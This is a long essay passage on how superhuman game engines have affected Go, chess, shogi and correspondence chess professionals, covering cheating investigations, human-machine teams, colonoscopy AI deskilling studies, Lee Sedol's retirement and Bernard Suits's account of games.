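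Go and chess have no hidden cards, but their players also make mistakes, and different players make different ones. KataGo's win rate is based on play at its own level, so it doesn't account for the chance that a tired human will misplay the next ten moves. Carlsen chooses slightly inferior openings to avoid positions his opponents have memorised, and Shin gave up points against KataGo to keep the board simple.

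Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo in 2016 is the most famous case. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee says in his memoir that he would not have played the winning move against a human and chose it to make the computer miscalculate. He then felt that he had cheated, played the last game without trying to trick the computer, and lost. The move may well have been his best chance against AlphaGo, though it was not the best move against perfect play.

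This still leaves the engine with a lot of authority. It can estimate how much a deviation loses, while the player has to guess how much it will gain. Against elite opponents, who make few large mistakes, the gain is often small, and a stubborn player can always claim to be choosing moves to suit the opponent. People may also lose their advantage in reading opponents. Researchers have already trained chess programs to predict the moves of human players, and a program that could predict a particular opponent's moves could recommend moves against that opponent.

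### What people still control

People still run the federations, write the rules, award the titles and decide when a player may consult an engine. Sponsors set the terms of Shin's match against KataGo, including the machine's time limit and which of its features to switch off. After AlphaGo beat Lee, the Korea Baduk Association gave the program an honorary 9-dan rank, according to the publisher O'Reilly, but the rank carried no authority over how the association ran Go.

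The points that White receives for moving second are an example of this division. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that tournaments have used values from 2.5 to 8, and that the usual ones today are 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The fairest value is about 7, according to tuesdaybornwhale's engine estimates. But with a whole number some games would end in a tie, so organisers accept a slightly unfair game to get a winner. An engine can estimate how unfair each value is, but not how much fairness matters compared with a clear result.

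The federations' survival shows that a machine can become the authority on good play without automatically gaining authority over how the game is run. But none of this is strong evidence that people could keep control if a machine competed for it. Go engines don't try to decide who holds a title or how long a tournament lasts, so the federations have never had to defend their powers against one.

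The companies that own engines have their own interests. DeepMind alone decided which of AlphaGo's games to publish and when to retire the program. If DeepMind had remained the only source of superhuman evaluations, it could have charged for them or demanded influence over how tournaments used them. Free engines prevented that, and players now don't depend on any single company for evaluations.

People have also kept some control over when to use engines. Morse says that some Go and chess broadcasters leave the engine's evaluation off the screen, depending on their audience and own preferences. Beheim notes that engines optimize only for winning and don't account for elegance, excitement or mental fatigue. A commentator can still call a losing move beautiful, and a player can choose a slightly worse move because it is less tiring to play.

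## Banning the machine from the work or sharing the work with it

A Go professional can study with KataGo until minutes before a tournament game but may not consult it once the game starts. Chess and shogi tournaments have the same rule, although players in all three games have learned much of what they know from engines. Most other occupations have no such rule. A doctor or an accountant can train with a program and also take its advice on real cases. So can a mathematician, although some decline to use AI.

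The Go and chess professionals who improved had trained with engines but had to make their decisions alone. Correspondence chess players are allowed to use engines on every move, and some doctors now work with AI on some days and without it on others. Comparing these groups helps separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the ban.

### Enforcing the ban

Chess organisers collect phones, scan players with metal detectors and delay live broadcasts so that an accomplice can't pass on an engine's moves in time. At the Spanish team championship in October 2024, officials found a phone hidden in a toilet, and FIDE later suspended the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko for cheating.

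More often, investigators have only the moves. They compare the moves with an engine's and look for players who match it more often than their level would predict. The 13-year-old Korean professional who confessed in 2020 stood out clearly on this measure, but someone who cheats on only a few moves is much harder to detect.

A chess player who normally finds the engine's first choice on half of all moves should match it on about 135 of 270 moves over nine games of 30 moves each. If each move is like a coin toss, the standard deviation is √(270 × ½ × ½), or about 8.2 moves. If the player secretly gets help on three critical moves per game, or 27 in total, the expected number of matches rises by only 13.5, because the player would have found about half of those moves anyway. This is 1.6 standard deviations above normal, and about one honest player in twenty would score that high by luck.

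A federation that acts on such weak evidence will accuse many innocent people. Suppose it checks 50,000 tournament performances a year, 50 of which involve cheating. If it accuses everyone with a score that only one honest player in 1,000 would reach, it will accuse about 50 honest players a year. If it waits for a score that only one in 100,000 would reach, it will accuse one honest player every two years. But reaching that score takes 35 extra matches with the machine's moves (4.3 standard deviations), so the typical cheat would need help on about eight moves per game.

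Training with engines makes cheating even harder to detect, because honest players now choose engine moves more often. Many of today's Go professionals would look suspicious if judged by how often players' moves matched an engine's in 2015.

### Miura, Niemann and the cost of suspicion

In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura, days before he was due to challenge Akira Watanabe for the Ryūō title, one of the most valuable in shogi. Other players had noticed that he often left the board during games and that some of his moves closely matched a program's. Another player took his place in the match.

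In December, after the title match had ended, an independent committee reported that it had found no evidence that Miura had cheated. It found none on his devices, and video did not show a half-hour absence that one opponent had reported. The match rates proved little, because other players had similar ones and the figure for a single game changed when investigators ran the program again. The association's president resigned, and it later reached a settlement with Miura.

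In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American chess player, beat Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis, and Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating over the board. Chess.com, the largest chess website, published an investigation concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It found no conclusive evidence that he had cheated over the board, and neither did Kenneth Regan, whose methods for estimating players' strength from their moves are also used to detect cheating.

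Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A judge dismissed the case, and the parties settled in 2023. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Niemann still competes at the highest level and finished fifth at the FIDE Freestyle World Championship in February 2026 (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*).

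Niemann's online record made Carlsen's suspicion more reasonable, but it could not show what happened in one game in St. Louis. Niemann could not prove his innocence either, because a strong player who gets a single engine hint at the right moment can play almost the same moves as one who gets no help.

Chess officials now have to deal with public accusations of cheating as well as cheating itself. In November 2025 Fortune carried an Associated Press report that FIDE had filed a complaint against the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik after the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky died at 29. Kramnik had publicly questioned Naroditsky's online results for about a year, and Naroditsky had denied cheating. Online play is especially prone to such disputes because players sit at home, where officials can't search the room.

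### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence chess players send each other moves over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines. Players in the 2020–22 championship final had 50 days for every ten moves.

Jon Edwards, the American who won that final, thinks that engines have nearly put an end to winning. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. (Berliner later wrote the backgammon program that beat a champion in 1979.) The result tables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* fill in some of the decline since then:

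| Championship final | Winner's wins minus losses, over 16 games |
|---|---|
| 5th (1965–68) | 12 |
| 24th (2009–11) | 6 |
| 29th (2015–18) | 3 |
| 32nd (2020–22) | 2 |
| 33rd (2022–25) | 1 (ten joint winners) |

According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd final were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Without that player's games, the draw rate rises from 88% to 97%. One of Edwards's two wins came from a clerical error.

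*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of the former chess champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players whose games against him were unfinished shared the title. The other six missed out because they had already drawn with him.

The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, and every finished game was a draw, according to Tani's 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

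Edwards maintains that he still contributed something. *Human champion of computer chess* (2023) describes the key ideas in his recent games as "computer checked but human inspired and directed." In one of his older games, for example, he reached a position from a well-known opening book where engines preferred castling because it kept an extra pawn, but the resulting endgame was a certain draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to an endgame he could win. The engines of the time did not look far enough ahead to find it.

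Stronger engines based on neural networks have left few such chances. In the 2020–22 final, Edwards tried to beat Sergey Osipov by luring a black pawn forward one square at a time, a plan too long for the engines to calculate. He needed 37 moves to force one advance. He believed he could force the next one too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

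This is the champion's own account, and the results don't show what an engine would have scored without him. If organisers entered an unassisted engine in the next final and it also drew every game, the human contribution would look very small. Some observers already think it is. During the 33rd final, Uri Blass predicted in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move.

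Players have tried to make results meaningful again. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many tournaments at about 98% and describes an alternative scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win is worth five points, and a draw gives three points to a player who is ahead in material at the end and one to the opponent. If material is level, both get two. Thirteen strong players began testing the system in November 2025. In another experimental event, discussed in the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski), games start from preset openings like those in engine tournaments, because otherwise the engines would draw.

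ICCF could also have banned engines in some tournaments. According to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, its rules committee discussed a separate engine-free division, but a majority did not support it. A ban would be very hard to enforce because players work at home for years and officials would have little to judge except the moves.

Correspondence chess still attracts players at its lower levels despite engines. Entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. But Tani could find only 15 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, instead of the usual 17, and is unsure of filling the next one.

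### When a human adds something to an engine

Garry Kasparov proposed combining human and machine play a year after he lost to Deep Blue. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov called this "advanced chess." The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He later explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. That left the players to compete on strategy, where they were closer.

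In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Several grandmasters took part with engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They compared several engines' suggestions and knew which engine to trust in each kind of position. Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, did not reach the final rounds. Kasparov drew the influential conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse method.

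One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, and human–machine teams did not keep their advantage. They still did well in a large freestyle event in 2014, but an engine playing without human help won a similar event in 2017. The amateurs' skill in 2005 was correcting known weaknesses in particular engines, so it became less useful as programmers fixed them.

A player who always accepts the engine's move adds nothing to it. To help, the player has to overrule the engine, and on average the gains from doing so have to exceed the losses. If *p* is the chance that the player is right to overrule it, then:

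average contribution = *p* × gain when right − (1 − *p*) × loss when wrong

If the gains and losses are equally large, the player's contribution to the engine's play is positive only when the player is right in more than half of their disagreements. In the earlier example, the engine chose the better move in 95 of 100 positions and the professional in 80. They disagreed in 23 positions, and the professional was right in four of those.

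| How the professional uses the engine | Correct choices out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows it | 95 |
| Always overrules it when they disagree | 80 |
| Overrules it three times and is right twice | 96 |

The team can therefore beat the engine even though the human is much weaker, as long as the human can recognise when the engine is likely to be wrong. That gets harder as the engine improves. If the engine were right 99.5% of the time and the professional were still right 80% of the time, the professional would be right in about one of every 51 disagreements. A professional who couldn't identify that one case would do best by never overriding the engine.

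In correspondence chess, the human may also gain nothing by finding a slightly better move, because the opponent's engine can still defend and draw. The human can still lose a game by entering the wrong move.

People can contribute more in jobs that combine several tasks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that human scientists still surpass machines in some respects, such as their practical feel for experiments and their judgment of which questions matter. A scientist can therefore improve a team without beating the machine at data analysis. In chess the only task is choosing the next move, so a human partner has no separate task to take on.

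### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in randomised trials they have raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average.

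In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors who are used to AI assistance have to work without it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and the examination date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets and had an average of more than 27 years of experience.

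Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Differences in the patients' age and sex don't explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27% before the researchers adjusted for such differences and by 31% after they did.

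Other differences are harder to rule out. The doctors did not record why more than a third of the patients had come. The second period was in winter, during Poland's Omicron wave, which may have changed who came. The doctors also seem to have been busier in the second period. The data include 1,382 colonoscopies from that period, with and without AI, 74% more than the 795 from the first, even after the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. Tired or hurried doctors could miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

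The consequences for patients are also unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063. But there were so few that the study could have missed a substantial change.

If AI did cause the fall, it probably changed the doctors' habits rather than their ability. The study includes 734 AI-assisted examinations, about 39 per doctor. That seems too few to erase decades of experience in recognising adenomas, but it could be enough to teach someone to wait for a mark on the screen. This fits an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, which found that people's eyes travelled less across the image when they had AI assistance.

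In a reply with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have redirected their attention. With a machine detecting polyps, doctors could concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths mattered. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the system off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it.

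The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that the trials favouring AI could overstate its benefit, because the comparison group will do badly if doctors become worse at unaided examinations during a trial.

#### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different design in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

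| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 1,000 or fewer earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Some of that gain seems to remain in the last column, but it almost disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors, because several doctors with low detection rates performed few examinations in the final phase. Neither group performed measurably better or worse after using AI than before.

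This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have had a habit of relying on it that fades once the system is gone. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid little attention to its marks and never come to depend on it. The researchers could also have missed a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

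A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in unaided detection. But doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. A short-term drop is plausible among doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but there is little evidence of a permanent loss of skill.

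### The ban or the motive to improve

Professional Go players got better at playing unaided after engines arrived, whereas the Polish doctors may have got worse at unaided examinations. One explanation is that Go players can't use engines during tournaments. Another is that they have an unusually strong motive to improve, since their titles and income depend on winning.

Correspondence chess suggests that wanting to win isn't enough to make players work on their unaided play. Some devote years to a single tournament, but because they are allowed to use engines, they can improve their chances by buying faster computers and searching databases, and they gain little by learning to play well alone. Researchers have not measured whether their unaided play has suffered.

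A ban isn't enough to preserve skill either. On days when the AI was off during the trial, the Polish doctors worked much as players do under a tournament ban, and their detection rate apparently still fell. They had no title or prize at stake, whereas a Go professional who grew used to waiting for KataGo's advice would soon lose games and know why.

The ban probably explains more of the contrast, because it gives ambitious players a reason to build unaided skill. Go players wanted to win just as much before 2017. When engines arrived, the ban meant players could benefit from them only by learning from them before a game.

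Whether people work with the machine also affects how they learn. A tournament player has to choose each move alone and can check it with an engine only after the game. A polyp detector marks the spot while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may never find out whether they would have noticed it. People can still learn with such help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors.

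Part of the contrast may come from how much experts could learn from each machine, rather than from bans or motives. Go engines showed professionals better moves than any human knew. A polyp detector has less to teach doctors who already know what an adenoma looks like. It helps mainly by monitoring constantly, which doctors could come to rely on but couldn't learn from it.

A hospital could test these explanations by showing one group of doctors the AI's marks immediately and another group the marks only after they had finished inspecting each part of the bowel. Half the doctors in each group would also get regular reports on their unaided detection rates. If the delay mattered more than the reports, the order of work would explain much of the difference from Go, but if the reports mattered more, the doctors had mainly lacked a reason to keep looking as carefully as before.

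## What players say their work is for

A ban on engines gives professionals a reason to build unaided skill only if they still want to win tournaments. Shin Jin-seo and Lee Sedol agree that engines are stronger than any human, but they want different things from Go. Shin spends more than ten hours a day with AI, according to 羊城晚报, and still does not expect to beat it in an even game. Lee decided in 2019 that he no longer wanted to compete.

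### Six goods

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined paying a child in candy to play chess. A child who plays only for candy has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to want what MacIntyre called internal goods, which are things that chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill. Cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose. Candy, money and fame are external goods, because people can get them in other ways.

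A game can give people at least six goods, and a stronger machine affects each of them differently:

| Good | What it requires | Effect of a stronger machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Getting better at something difficult | Small, and often helpful |
| Discovery | Finding something that nobody knew | Large, because the machine usually finds good moves first |
| Being the best | Having no superior | Total if machines count, none if only people do |
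| Beauty | Games that people admire | Depends on whether people care who had the idea |
| Company | Opponents, friends and teachers | Small, apart from online cheating |
| A living | Sponsors, spectators or pupils who will pay | Depends on what they are paying for |

A player can still work out a good move alone, much as a student can prove an old theorem. Doing so builds the player's mastery but adds nothing to what other players know.

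### Lee Sedol from 2016 to 2026

Lee's first response to AlphaGo was to decide he had to study Go more. The 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues opens with his remark that AlphaGo's moves made him question human creativity and doubt the moves he knew.

When the Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

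But Lee had spent his youth chasing Lee Chang-ho, who seemed unbeatable. This gave him a goal, though one he could hope to reach. On a television show in June 2020, covered by Kim Seul-gi in *Lee Sedol*, he called Lee Chang-ho the AlphaGo of that time and "practically a god of Go." In 2001 he won the first two games of a final against Lee Chang-ho, lost the next three and cried bitterly. Two years later, he beat Lee Chang-ho.

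On the same show, Lee said he had also lost interest because AI made him question whether Go, which he had learned as a form of scholarship and art, was really that valuable. He said he would not turn professional if he could start again. He regretted that players could now learn so easily from other people's games online, which has more to do with the internet than with AI.

Since then he has mostly talked about discovery and art. In a March 2024 interview with Google Korea, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he described Go before AI as two people thinking alone and then meeting to create a masterpiece. He said learning from AI felt like looking at an answer sheet. He had also missed human company during the match, because AlphaGo had no rhythm he could respond to.

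In *8 years later*, an article for Google's website, Lee (2024) wrote that students could learn far more from AI's games and that he was quite optimistic about the technology. But that July he told the New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. In the same interview, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted, he said he retired because he "could no longer enjoy the game."

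Lee often speaks at events run by organisations that promote AI, which may affect what he emphasises. In March 2026 he announced an era of collaboration while demonstrating a startup's product, as Kim Hyun-dong reports in *Can't stop AI in Go*. But he made the answer-sheet complaint to Google, so he doesn't just say what his hosts want to hear.

In February 2026 he told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that Go had become "a mind sport," whereas players had once sought something greater. He said that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Article* (Matovic, 2026).

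Lee Sedol gave his most precise account of what he had lost in an August 2026 interview with 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수[AI WORLD 2026]*. He had expected to advance the technique of Go, show other players a way forward and inspire them. Once everyone had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer do these things, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He joked that he may have been the first person to lose his job to AI. He said he would still accept the match against AlphaGo, which he considers an honour, but would prepare better.

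In a public talk nine days later, Lee sounded more hopeful about other players. He described the difference between himself and Shin as "heaven and earth" and said he would now need handicap stones against Shin, according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. He credited AI for the difference. He said players understood engines much better after studying them for years and had started to play a human kind of Go again.

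In February Lee thought the answer key had ended the art, but by September he thought that studying it could lead back to original play. The two views are compatible if copying an engine differs from understanding it. He had drawn that distinction in May at an event with Lee Chang-ho, where he said that what matters is whether a person can look at AI's answer and form new questions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho*. But he has not said that his former role has returned. Since retiring he has written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he told 연 that he was still looking for his main occupation.

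Lee's comparison with Shin is weak evidence of how much AI improved professionals in general, because Lee is 43, stopped competing seven years ago and has probably become weaker. He believes that AI has widened the gap between top players and the rest because the top players use it better, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). Michelle Kim reports that AI narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings. The data from Choi and colleagues slightly support her account, since weaker professionals reduced their opening errors a little more than stronger ones did. Lee could still be right about the later game, where memorised moves help less.

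AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. He had left the professional players' association in 2016 in a dispute over its rules and its deductions from prize money, and younger players had overtaken him by 2019. Interviews about AI will naturally give these other possible reasons less attention.

### Champions who kept playing

Ke Jie wept after losing his third game to AlphaGo in 2017. 羊城晚报 interprets this as the collapse of his faith in Go, but that is not his own statement. He was 19 and had won four world titles. He went on to win four more, so even if his faith in Go did collapse, he still wanted to beat other people.

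Shin was 15 when Lee's match ended, and engines have been part of nearly his whole adult career. The day after he beat KataGo with a two-stone head start, he told 부산일보, a newspaper from his home city, that he did not think he had won (*신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, 2026). He said the best result was his new conviction that he could narrow the gap. The challenge had felt like a wall, but he became more confident as he prepared. He sees AI as something to understand rather than imitate.

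Shin thus measures his own mastery against the engine, although he does not expect to overtake it. Lee, by contrast, saw the existence of an unbeatable player as a reason to stop. Another man, also quoted in Kim's article, calls himself possibly one of the strongest human players and shares Shin's attitude. He says that with AI around he can't be so arrogant, and that it gives him "a reason to keep improving."

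The Decoder describes the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as more measured about AI than Lee. Kasparov's attitude took a long time to soften. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, he suggested that people had secretly helped the machine, and he demanded a rematch. By 2017, when he published *Deep Thinking*, he was much milder about the match and argued that people should work with machines. Lee gave his bleakest interviews eight years after AlphaGo, so a fair comparison would be with Kasparov in 2005, when he retired while still ranked first in the world and went into Russian politics.

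Carlsen was six when Deep Blue won. He has said he doesn't regard computers as opponents and finds it more interesting to beat people. In 2019 he credited AlphaZero with influencing his style. He remained the best human player in the world, but engines made part of the work duller. He gave up the classical world title in 2023 because he had lost the motivation to defend it, and he has promoted Fischer Random chess as a way to escape memorised openings.

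Lee and Kasparov were in their thirties when a machine beat them, while Carlsen and Shin grew up with strong engines or adapted to them early. People who chose a game knowing that machines were better at it, or soon would be, may never have expected to be the highest authority on it. This is plausible, but four champions are too few to test it.

### Teachers, amateurs and the limits of famous voices

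Most people who play Go never had a chance of being the best or of changing opening theory, so an engine can hardly take those things from them. Nate Morse, the American teacher, took up Go after AlphaGo beat Lee. He tells Lantz that weaker players can ignore engines and still have a good time. After his early games, he would guess where he had gone wrong and try something else in the next one, without knowing whether it was better. He calls Go "an exploration with the other player" and thinks people who expect an answer sheet will only get frustrated.

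Morse believes AI has mostly improved Go's culture, except for online cheating, which he says is very common. Cheating damages the companionship players get from a game, because they can no longer be sure they are playing a person.

Morse also says that top professionals mostly no longer apply what they learn from playing engines when they play people. This supports Lee's remark about a return to human Go, although Morse admits he doesn't know much about how top professionals work with engines. Michelle Kim reported that other players say the first 50 moves still often follow AI.

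None of this testimony can show how most professionals feel, because journalists seek out champions, particularly those who played a famous match against a machine. The Korea Baduk Association had 456 professional players in December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A New Chapter for Korea Baduk Association*, and only a few of them could ever realistically claim to be the best in the world. Journalists are less likely to find a middling professional who quietly stopped entering tournaments, or a child whose parents decided against a Go career.

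A useful survey would ask a random sample of active and former professionals to rank the six goods before it mentions AI. Researchers could also compare resignations and applications to turn professional before and after 2016, since people's decisions reveal things that interviews miss.

At least some families still choose the profession. Yoo Hajun, who was born about three months after Lee lost to AlphaGo, became the youngest professional in Korean history in December 2025, at nine years and six months. Cho Hunhyun had held the record since 1962.

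### Players, audiences and prize money

Professionals can earn a living from a game only if other people care about it. Chess and Go have had different fortunes here:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Chess.com had 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025 | Japan's leisure survey estimated over 10 million players in the early 1980s and about 2 million in 2016 |
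| Audience | In January 2023, Chess.com had over 10 million active members in one day | DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched Lee play AlphaGo |
| Prizes | The world championship match paid $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024 | The Ing Cup, an international title, paid its winner $400,000 in both 1988 and 2024 |

These figures measure different things. Many people have several Chess.com accounts or have abandoned the one they opened, and the Japanese survey changed its method over the years. Still, chess clearly gained players online long after machines had surpassed people, and Go had lost most of its Japanese players before AlphaGo existed.

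Adjusted for US inflation, the two prizes have each lost more than 60% of their value. Chess professionals now have other sources of income, including streaming and events such as the Esports World Cup, which offered $1.5 million in chess prizes in 2025.

The chess boom followed the pandemic, the spread of fast online games and streaming, and Netflix's drama *The Queen's Gambit*, which 62 million households watched in its first four weeks. It began more than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, so that victory can't explain it. Engines may have helped by showing casual viewers who was ahead, but this can hardly explain the difference between chess and Go, because Go broadcasts use engines in the same way.

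Go is also harder to follow, has fewer English-speaking stars and, in Japan, depends heavily on newspaper sponsorship. In 2023 the sponsors of the Honinbo, Japan's oldest Go title, announced a cut in the winner's prize from ¥28 million to ¥8.5 million. The newspaper behind it, like most newspapers, was losing readers.

Shogi, like Go in Japan, has newspaper sponsors, and machines overtook the professionals in both games at about the same time. Yet Sota Fujii, whose winning streak as a teenager had made him a national celebrity, earned about ¥186 million in 2023, a record for a shogi player. Stronger machines therefore do not necessarily ruin a profession's income, and one exciting player can affect it more than they do.

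Lee wrote in 2024 that Go had become even more popular in South Korea after his match. Google reported at the time of the match that searches for Go rules and boards had spiked, but curiosity about one event may not last. In 2023, the television drama *The Glory*, whose heroine uses Go in a revenge plot, made more people interested in the game, according to the Korea Baduk Association's secretary general, cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game*. Neither Lee's claim nor the secretary general's comes with a count of players.

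If Koreans are playing less Go, AI is only one possible reason. They are also playing fewer video games, which Asia News Network's *Game over?* attributes partly to streaming services, short videos and watching others play.

The number of professionals is a poor guide to a game's popularity, because associations decide how many to admit and most keep their status for life. The number of trainees hoping to turn professional would be more informative if it covered many years. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, had about 60 in fiscal 2024.

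People will still pay to see someone test the limits of human play. Wealthy Korean fans sponsored Shin's 2026 match against KataGo, with 300 million won and a car at stake. But AI could have sped up Go's decline in some countries. Ruling this out would require yearly figures on players and audiences, collected the same way before and after 2016.

### Games as unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why a game can survive a better machine. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." His full definition has four parts:

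1. The players pursue a goal that they could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. They may use only the means that the rules permit.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
4. The players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

On Suits's account, a stronger machine does not make Go pointless, just as cars did not make running races pointless. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but the rules forbid this because there would then be no game. Consulting KataGo is likewise a more efficient way to surround territory, and tournament organisers forbid it for the same reason.

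Top-level correspondence chess is a good test of Suits's account because its rules allow engines. Players no longer have to overcome the main obstacle by themselves, so the account predicts that the contest will suffer. It has suffered, with almost every game in the latest finals ending in a draw and organisers struggling to find enough qualified players. Fischer Random chess, by contrast, restores an obstacle that players had lowered by memorising engine moves before the game.

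Thomas Hurka, another philosopher, argued that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself, even if the goal is trivial. Finding a brilliant move unaided is still difficult for a person, although KataGo can find it in a second.

Lee is a harder case, because the contest survived and he still felt that he had lost what mattered. Suits's definition of a game, which requires players to choose unnecessary obstacles, helps to explain this. Lee was also using the game to find out the truth about Go. Before 2017, hard thinking was the most efficient way to do that, so it was not an unnecessary obstacle.

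Once engines could find good moves faster, anyone who searched for them without an engine was choosing the slower way. By Suits's definition, that made the search itself a game. Lee's complaint that Go is now a mind sport describes this change well. Even if Suits is right about games, his account may offer little comfort to someone who valued Go as a way of finding things out.

Suits anticipated this reaction. In his book, he imagines a utopia where machines supply everything people need and computers already hold all scientific knowledge. One inhabitant wants to make discoveries anyway, so he works on solved problems without looking up the answers. This makes his research a game, like doing a crossword without checking the solution. Suits then imagines that many people would decide a life of mere games was not worth living, and that some would convince themselves the old problems needed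 solving again.

Go players still have something to discover. Lee complains in his memoir, Blue Roof Politics reports, that AlphaGo turned Go into a game with a predetermined answer. Mathematically, Go always had one, since perfect play exists whether or not anyone knows it, but even KataGo has not found it. Engines also don't explain most of their moves, so a player who worked out the principles behind them would tell the community something new.

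Lee hoped to lead other players to new ideas, whereas this work would start from ideas that a machine found first. The experiment with AlphaZero and the four grandmasters suggested that researchers with access to an engine's internal calculations may be better placed to do it than professionals. Shin seems content to treat the engine's moves as a puzzle worth solving. Lee asks in the memoir whether a professional is now just "a pro gamer." Suits would have seen nothing wrong with that, but it was not what Lee had trained for since childhood.

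## Fields that are paid for their output

People value storm forecasting for its output. A shipping company that learned its forecast came entirely from a machine would ask only whether the forecast was accurate. Tournament Go is different because people value it as a practice, which means that they want humans to do it. Spectators would feel cheated if they learned that both players in a final had secretly relayed KataGo's moves, however good the moves were.

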